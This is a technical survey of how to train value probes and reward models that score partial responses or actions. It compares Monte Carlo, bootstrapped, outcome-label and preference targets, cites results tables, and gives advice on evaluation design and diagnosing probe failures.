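Most preference data covers finished responses, but a value probe often has to score unfinished ones. Reward models trained on finished responses do this badly. Nikulkov trained seven such models with the standard loss, which uses only the score at the last token, and compared the scores of preferred and rejected responses halfway through. The preferred response scored higher in 48.0% to 60.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

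Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. If rₖ is the score after token k and r_K is the final score, the loss for each response gains

0.01 × Σ (rₖ − r_K)² + 0.1 × Σ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)²

The first term is a Monte Carlo target that uses the model's own final score instead of an observed return. The second is a one-step TD target. A stop-gradient holds r_K and rₖ₊₁ fixed, so the comparisons determine how the model scores finished responses, and the added terms train it to predict those scores earlier in the response.

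| Base model | Halfway, standard loss | Halfway, added terms | Finished, standard loss | Finished, added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
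| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

Accuracy at the halfway point rose for every model, though by only 5.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy on finished responses barely changed. At the two smallest sizes, another method, ImplicitPRM, did better at the halfway point (73.6% and 75.3%) but about six points worse on finished responses.

Either added term produces most of the gain by itself. In separate tests on the Llama model, the Monte Carlo term alone reached 80.3% accuracy at the halfway point and the TD term alone reached 82.1%, while accuracy on finished responses fell by about one point or less. Larger weights caused larger drops. Nikulkov states that removing the stop-gradient makes the drop worse, but the published figures for the Monte Carlo term show the opposite. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy on finished responses was 90.8% without the stop-gradient and 88.3%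 with it.

The main results come from a preference dataset on which reward models reach over 90% accuracy. On the noisier HH-RLHF data, the added terms raised the Llama model's accuracy halfway through a response from 53.3% to 66.1%. The halfway scores only approximately predict the final ones. They vary too little, so a response that scores above average halfway through tends to end up further above average. They also predict how responses in the training data continue, which may differ from how the policy would continue them.

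Training updated the whole network in all these models, so the added terms could change what the hidden states contain at intermediate tokens. A probe on a frozen model can use the same targets. It is first fit to comparisons of finished responses, then trained to predict the resulting scores from earlier hidden states. But it can only use information those hidden states already contain. The near-chance results of the standard models don't show that the relevant information is missing, because the standard loss never trains the scores at intermediate tokens. A separate probe on the same hidden states might do better, but Nikulkov didn't test one.

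## Choosing a target and testing the choice

Outcome labels are a sensible starting point for a task that either succeeds or fails. They require one grade per episode, and a probe trained on them estimates the chance of success directly. The other three targets are worth the extra work when the grader, the recordings or the goal of the task make outcome labels a poor fit.

### From the task to the target

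The grader matters most, because more data can't fix a grading error that varies with the action. Before training, an experimenter can hand-check a sample of grades for each kind of action the probe will compare. If the grader misses a similar share of successes after every kind, collecting more rollouts is enough. If it misses a much larger share after one kind of action than another, the experimenter should repair the grader first.

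When no grader is good enough but people can tell which of two attempts is better, comparisons are the only option left. Both attempts in a pair should come from the same decision, and the judges should know whether to assess the action or its result. A probe trained on comparisons can rank candidates, but it can't support a rule that stops a robot when the score falls below a fixed threshold. If a reliable grader exists, there is little point in turning its outcomes into comparisons, because both methods estimate the log-odds of success and comparisons discard ties.

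If a late success is as good as an early one, the discount factor γ should be 1. Otherwise, the experimenter can work out γ from a trade they would accept. Someone who would give up a tenth of the success rate to finish 100 steps sooner needs γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.9, so γ is about 0.999. A γ of 0.99 would mean giving up 63% of the success rate for the same speedup.

Returns and outcomes describe the policy that produced them. If a different policy will act, its hidden states will also differ, so the experimenter has to run it over the old recordings whichever target they choose. To get labels that fit the new policy, they can sample new rollouts from it or use a bootstrapped target that averages over the actions it would take next. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so this average is easy to compute. For a robot with continuous movements, the experimenter has to estimate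 it from sampled actions.

The ability to restart from a saved state affects which data to collect more than which target to use. With restarts, the experimenter can try several candidate actions at the same decision and label each with its own outcome. Otherwise, the probe must learn to rank actions from similar situations elsewhere in the data. Bootstrapping is more useful in that case because it can combine what happened just after one action with what happened later in other episodes. It can also use recordings that stop before the task is finished.

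Long episodes are another reason to bootstrap, because each one takes more compute to run and a single action usually changes the outcome less. They don't necessarily make the labels noisier, since the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is p(1 − p) at any episode length. When rewards arrive throughout the episode, however, the variance of the return can grow with length, and a λ-weighted target is then worth testing against the plain return.

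The table compares the four targets, using the robot's choice between A (60% success) and B (50%). The last column lists errors that remain with unlimited data.

| Target | What it estimates | Main error | Data cost | What could put B above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo return | Average discounted return under the policy that made the rollouts | Scatter of single returns | Complete episodes | A is slower, and γ is too low for the task |
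| Bootstrapped target | The same average, if the probe's later predictions are right | Bias in those predictions | Stored transitions, which may come from unfinished episodes | The probe overrates a state that B leads to |
| Outcome label | Chance of success under the policy that made the rollouts | Scatter and grading errors | Complete episodes and one grade each | The grader misses more of A's successes |
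| Preference comparison | Order of the candidates by the judge's standard | Bias in the judge | One or two judgements per pair | The judge favours something about B, such as length |

### Direct comparisons from other settings

Two older studies compared observed returns with bootstrapping under controlled conditions. Both trained whole networks, so their results may partly reflect changes to the features.

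Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a model to score partial responses and used the scores to steer a frozen language model. They trained this prefix scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE labels every partial response with the reward of the finished one, which makes it a Monte Carlo target. CD-Q labels a partial response with

Σ π(z | text so far) × V(text so far + z)

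where the sum covers every possible next token z and a stop-gradient holds the label fixed. At the end of the response, the label is the actual reward. Averaging over all next tokens removes the noise that an ordinary TD(0) label gets from the one token the model happened to sample.

The two versions also need different data. CD-FUDGE learns the base model's values only if the base model wrote the responses. CD-Q can learn from responses written by other models, but it needs the base model's token probabilities during training. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, CD-FUDGE's predictions were noisy and CD-Q's matched the true lengths better, most clearly when comparing pairs. This supports using bootstrapping to reduce noise, although length is an unusual reward because it can be measured without error.

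In *TD or not TD* (2018), Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues got a more mixed result with game agents. They implemented the algorithms in one software framework and trained each for 60 million steps. One agent learned from bootstrapped targets with up to 20 real rewards, and another from Monte Carlo returns that counted rewards only up to a fixed horizon. The table gives their average scores, where higher is better.

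| Game | Monte Carlo, fixed horizon | Bootstrapped, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (Atari) | 12,708 | 4,276 |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | 1,221 | 1,888 |
| Frostbite (Atari) | 1,311 | 3,875 |
| Pong (Atari) | −4.2 | 8.9 |
| Beam Rider (Atari) | 1,839 | 9,088 |
| Navigation (3D) | 84.4 | 75.7 |
| Battle (3D) | 35.9 | 32.4 |
| Battle 2 (3D) | 17.5 | 16.0 |

Bootstrapping did better in four of the five Atari games, and Monte Carlo did better in all three games with a first-person 3D view. Amiranashvili and colleagues then varied one property at a time in a 3D maze where the agent collects health kits. They delayed the reward by up to 32 steps, cut the number of kits from 16 to 2, and changed the wall textures after every episode. Fixed-horizon Monte Carlo was no worse than bootstrapping even with sparse or delayed rewards, and it performed particularly well with visual variety. For returns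 without a fixed horizon, a mixture of the two targets worked best.

The fixed horizon limits how far this result applies to value probes. If the only reward comes at the end of a 200-step episode, a 32-step horizon gives a label of 0 to every state more than 32 steps before the end. The Monte Carlo agent, unlike the bootstrapped agent, also learned to predict returns over several shorter horizons.

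Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't confirm or overturn these results for frozen probes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues trained the same probe on both targets. In the TDRM study of reward models, the bootstrapped part of the target rarely affected the labels. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the critic for a language-model agent mainly on real returns, with an additional one-step target. Success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, rose from 63.5% to 87.5%. But the method also trains the policy on comparisons between candidates, so the result doesn't show how much the mixed target contributed.

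### A matched comparison

An experimenter therefore has to test which target works best for a particular policy. Everything except the target should stay the same, including the stored hidden states, the layer, the probe size and the rollout budget.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* compared a probe with a full-size critic. Both learned from the same rollouts, but only the probe could use information from the response. The result therefore shows that the probe is useful, but doesn't establish that it is a better way to learn from the same information.

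A fair comparison of targets holds everything else fixed except the penalty on large weights. Discounted returns, 0-or-1 labels and comparisons differ in scale and in loss, so the same penalty can be weak for one and strong for another. A fair test therefore tries the same number of penalties for each target and picks the one whose probe ranks best on a validation set. The same applies to the layer unless the experimenter fixes it in advance.

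One reasonable way to match the data is an equal-data test, in which all four targets use the same rollouts. For example, restarting from 500 decisions and running one rollout after each of four candidates gives 2,000 rollouts. These supply returns, outcomes, transitions for bootstrapping, and comparisons between candidates at the same decision. Any difference in ranking then comes from the target.

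In a test with equal budgets, each target gets the data that suits it best. If episodes last 200 steps, 1,000 complete episodes take 200,000 policy steps. Restarting halfway through leaves about 100 steps per rollout, so 2,000 restarted rollouts take about the same number. If the experimenter has no existing recordings to restart from, the steps needed to reach those states count as well. Human judgements need to be budgeted separately. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 comparisons take almost 17 hours, and showing every pair in both orders doubles that.

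Both tests should cover several numbers of episodes, because the target that does best with 100 may not do best with 10,000. The experimenter should also repeat the training on different samples of episodes. If the same target gives quite different rankings across samples, a small lead over another target is only weak evidence that it is better.

### Testing on held-out decisions

The test set should contain decisions from tasks or problems that none of the probes trained on. At each decision, the policy samples several candidates, and the experimenter continues each one many times with the policy that will act. The average outcome for each candidate stands in for its true value. The experimenter can then compute each probe's pairwise accuracy and the value lost by choosing the candidate it scores highest.

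Luo and colleagues chose candidates at each web-shop decision by sampling 48 actions from the model and keeping only valid clicks on products. They then kept the model's most likely action and up to two of the most common alternatives. This tests the probe on actions the model might take, but a full report would also give the number of decisions that dropped out because the model always chose the same product.

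When comparing two probes, adding decisions usually helps more than adding continuations per decision. Suppose there are 200 decisions and the probes pick different candidates at 60 of them. The other 140 contribute zero to the difference in value. With 40 fresh continuations for each chosen candidate and success rates near 50%, rollout noise adds a standard error of only about 0.004 to the average difference over all 200 decisions. Variation between decisions adds more, and only more decisions can reduce it.

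The probes should then control complete episodes, because success at isolated decisions may not lead to success over a whole episode. Zhang and colleagues tested guided and random selection on matching episodes and compared the results in pairs, which removes some of the variation due to chance. They also left out two tasks in which the robot already succeeded in 98% and 100% of trials, because no selector could do noticeably better.

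The way the policy samples its candidates has to stay fixed too. In small runs of 20 episodes on the drawer task, Zhang and colleagues found that guided selection did 65 points better than random choice at a sampling temperature of 0.7, but 10 points worse at 0.3, where the samples are less varied. The runs are too small to give reliable figures, but they show why two probes should rank the same sets of candidates.

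The results should also include computing time. Guided selection took more than 20 times as long per episode as the robot policy's ordinary decoding. An experimenter could use that time for something else, such as a larger policy.

### Short-run reward against an added value estimate

When a selector tries each candidate in a simulator, it already has the rewards from those trials, so a value probe is useful only if it adds information the rewards lack. Zhang and colleagues' robot selector used both the rewards and a probe, so a cleaner test would compare four selection methods: a random pick, the rewards alone, the probe alone, and the two together.

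Admoni and colleagues ran part of this comparison in Craftax, where rewards could arrive during the 20-step trials.

| How the agent picked among seven continuations | Average return |
|---|---|
| No branching | 32.09 |
| At random | 32.00 |
| Highest reward during the trial | 35.40 |
| Reward during the trial plus the value head's estimate | 36.21 |

The rewards alone produced 80% of the gain. The value head added 0.81 to the average return, but in a later run with 12 seeds, the standard error of the average return was 0.77, so it isn't clear that the value head helped.

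Most of this gain came from keeping lucky continuations. When Admoni and colleagues gave all seven continuations the same random events, the average return over only 30 episodes was 31.53, about the same as without branching. They also calculated that if the agent kept only the best first action and discarded the rest of the trial, it would capture 10.6% of the gain within the 20 steps. Selecting for luck may also have made catastrophic episodes more common, as their share rose from 3.0% to 6.1% in an exploratory comparison.

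Gao and colleagues found the opposite balance on ALFWorld, where the policy is rewarded only for completing the task. At every step, the policy proposed four actions. They tried each one in a copy of the environment, and a critic scored the resulting state. The critic was a language model with a small set of added weights, trained during reinforcement learning, so it was not a frozen probe.

| How the agent picked among four actions | Success rate |
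|---|---|
| One sampled action | 54.4% |
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| An action that finishes the task at once, otherwise majority vote | 59.5% |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of the real next state | 70.4% |

Here the immediate reward accounts for only 2.6 of the 13.5 points gained over majority vote. The other 10.9 points depend on estimating the value of states where the task is unfinished. A value estimate is therefore most useful when rewards arrive after the trial ends, and it may add little when the trial contains most of the rewards that differ between candidates.

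The world model in the table is a network that predicts the next observation, so the agent doesn't have to try each action. Using it preserved most of the gain. Its predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. This makes actions taken to gather information hard to value from its predictions.

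### Reliability when candidates are close

The critic in the ALFWorld test improved success considerably even though it was poor at ranking most pairs. Gao and colleagues continued each candidate three times from randomly chosen states and compared the success rates with the critic's scores. Of the 195 pairs with different success rates, the critic ordered 57% correctly. It ordered 53% correctly in the half of the pairs where its scores were closest and 71% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. It also correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one candidate succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

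Part of the apparent weakness comes from the test. With three continuations each, A (60%) and B (50%) have different results 69.5% of the time. A comes out ahead in only 63% of those cases, so even a perfect probe would score 63% on such pairs. Results like these need to be compared with the best achievable score, which depends on the number of continuations. An experimenter can estimate that score by splitting the continuations in half and checking how often the two halves give the same order.

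The gap between scores predicts reliability, which is useful because a selector can measure the gap before it acts. An experimenter can group held-out pairs by score gap and measure accuracy in each group. If the higher-scoring candidate is better only about half the time when the gap is small, the selector can keep the policy's own choice unless the leading candidate is far enough ahead. Gao and colleagues do something similar during training by weighting each comparison according to how well earlier comparisons with similar gaps predicted real outcomes.

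The choice may still matter when the gap in scores is small. The probe may miss the feature that separates a good action from a bad one, and only rollouts can reveal that.

### How small errors compound

A selector usually makes many choices in an episode, and its mistakes add up. Suppose that at every decision the better candidate keeps the task on track 99% of the time and the worse one 95% of the time, and that going off track once means failure.

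| Chance of picking the better candidate | Success over 20 decisions | Success over 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 80% | 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 54% | 5% |

A probe that is right 80% of the time gets 85% of the best possible success rate over 20 decisions, but only 44% of it over 100. In the web shop, Luo and colleagues used a probe that was right on about 80% of pairs to edit the model's activations towards the better product at each choice. Average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.09, and they suggest that errors in a long episode may similarly have cancelled some of the gains.

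*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how errors in value estimates compound when a system samples each token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the estimated value. In one example, a model writes a string of H letters, choosing each from a, b and c with equal probability, and the string succeeds if it contains no c. After any start without a c, a and b are equally good. Suppose the value estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. The sampler then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

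With ε = 0.1, the probability of an a is 52.4% instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, this gives about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters, the shift is almost five standard deviations, so nearly every string is unlike those that correct values would produce. The distortion grows in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum. Every string still succeeds, so the error reduces variety without lowering the success rate.

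In the second example, the error in the value estimate lowers reward. Each letter is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the value estimate is one letter behind. With correct values, the sampler would pick 1 about 73% of the time. With the delayed estimate, both possible next letters get the same score, so the sampler picks 1 only half the time. The estimate still does very well in a pooled test. On random strings of 100 letters, it misses only the latest letter, so it explains 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the true value. A probe could have the same problem if it reads activations that don't yet reflect the latest action.

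As a remedy, Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the system delete tokens. At each step, their method keeps the current text, adds a token, or deletes the latest one. The weight for adding a token is the base model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the new text, and the weight for deleting one is the estimated value of the current text. If the final rewards are exact and the value estimates are within a fixed factor of the true values, the method produces finished responses with the right probabilities. However, the guaranteed running time is long, growing roughly with the cube of the response length.

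The test used small value networks trained on Monte Carlo rollouts. For one task, writing test cases for a Python function, the networks took a language model's pooled hidden states as input. Among successful responses, deletion reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92.2 to 69.8. It made no clear difference to the types of data in the test cases, and the share of distinct responses barely changed. A robot acting in the real world can't delete a movement, so it would have to do this kind of search in a simulator.

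Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors don't grow with length if the value estimates are consistent, meaning that the estimated value of a text equals the average estimated value of its possible continuations. Bootstrapped training pushes a probe towards consistency, while regression on returns doesn't enforce it. Bootstrapping might therefore have an advantage for long sequences of choices, but a linear probe may be unable to satisfy the consistency condition, and their experiments don't test it.

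### Symptoms and their causes

A high R² with rankings near chance usually means that the probe has learned which situations are easy. To check, the experimenter can subtract each decision's average from both the scores and the measured values, then recompute R². If it falls to about zero, the experimenter can train the same probe on differences between candidates at the same decision, using many rollouts for each candidate. If the rankings improve, the hidden states contained the information, but the probe didn't learn to use it from the original labels. If they don't improve, the cause may be the hidden states or a noisy test. The split-half check distinguishes these cases, because no probe could have done well if the two halves of the test rollouts disagree.

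If the probe ranks fast but risky actions first, the discount factor γ is the first thing to check. The experimenter can relabel the same rollouts with γ = 1 and refit the probe, which takes minutes. If the order changes, discounting was the cause. If it doesn't, the recordings may have stopped before slower attempts could succeed. The experimenter can test this by letting a sample of unfinished episodes run to the end. Discarding low returns to balance the data can also make risky actions rank too high. Finally, the fast action may really be safer for this policy, which the experimenter can test by running new rollouts after each candidate action.

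Nearly equal scores for all candidates aren't necessarily a fault. Taking the top score works even if the candidates differ by 0.001, so the first thing to check is whether the order is right. If it isn't, the experimenter should look at the measured values. When those are nearly equal too, the candidates may all be good or all be hopeless for this policy, and more training won't separate them. When the values do differ, several causes are possible:

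- A penalty that is too strong, in which case the scores spread out and the ranking improves when the experimenter reduces it.
- A missing stop-gradient in bootstrapped training, which shrinks gaps. Refitting with the label held fixed restores them.
- Hard labels that count any success among several rollouts as a 1. Refitting on the share of successes restores the lost differences.
- Hidden states that barely differ between candidates. Here, none of these changes helps, and the experimenter can try another layer or score the state several steps after each action.

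Some probes rank well only at the end of a response. This is partly unavoidable, because the candidates may have almost the same chance of success early on. Continuing several candidates from an early position shows whether their chances differ. If they do, the experimenter can train a separate probe on rollouts from that position alone. If that probe ranks the candidates well, this suggests the original target was the problem. For example, the labels may have covered only finished responses, or a low γ may have made the early labels too small to matter. With TD(0), the final reward may not have propagated far enough back, in which case more passes or a higher λ should improve the early rankings. If the separate probe fails despite plenty of rollouts, the early hidden states probably don't contain the information in a form the probe can use.

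A probe can also score well near the end of a response by reading an answer that the model has already written. Testing it again on text cut just before the answer distinguishes this from forecasting. If accuracy drops sharply, the probe can still help choose among finished responses but is of little use for deciding which unfinished one to continue.
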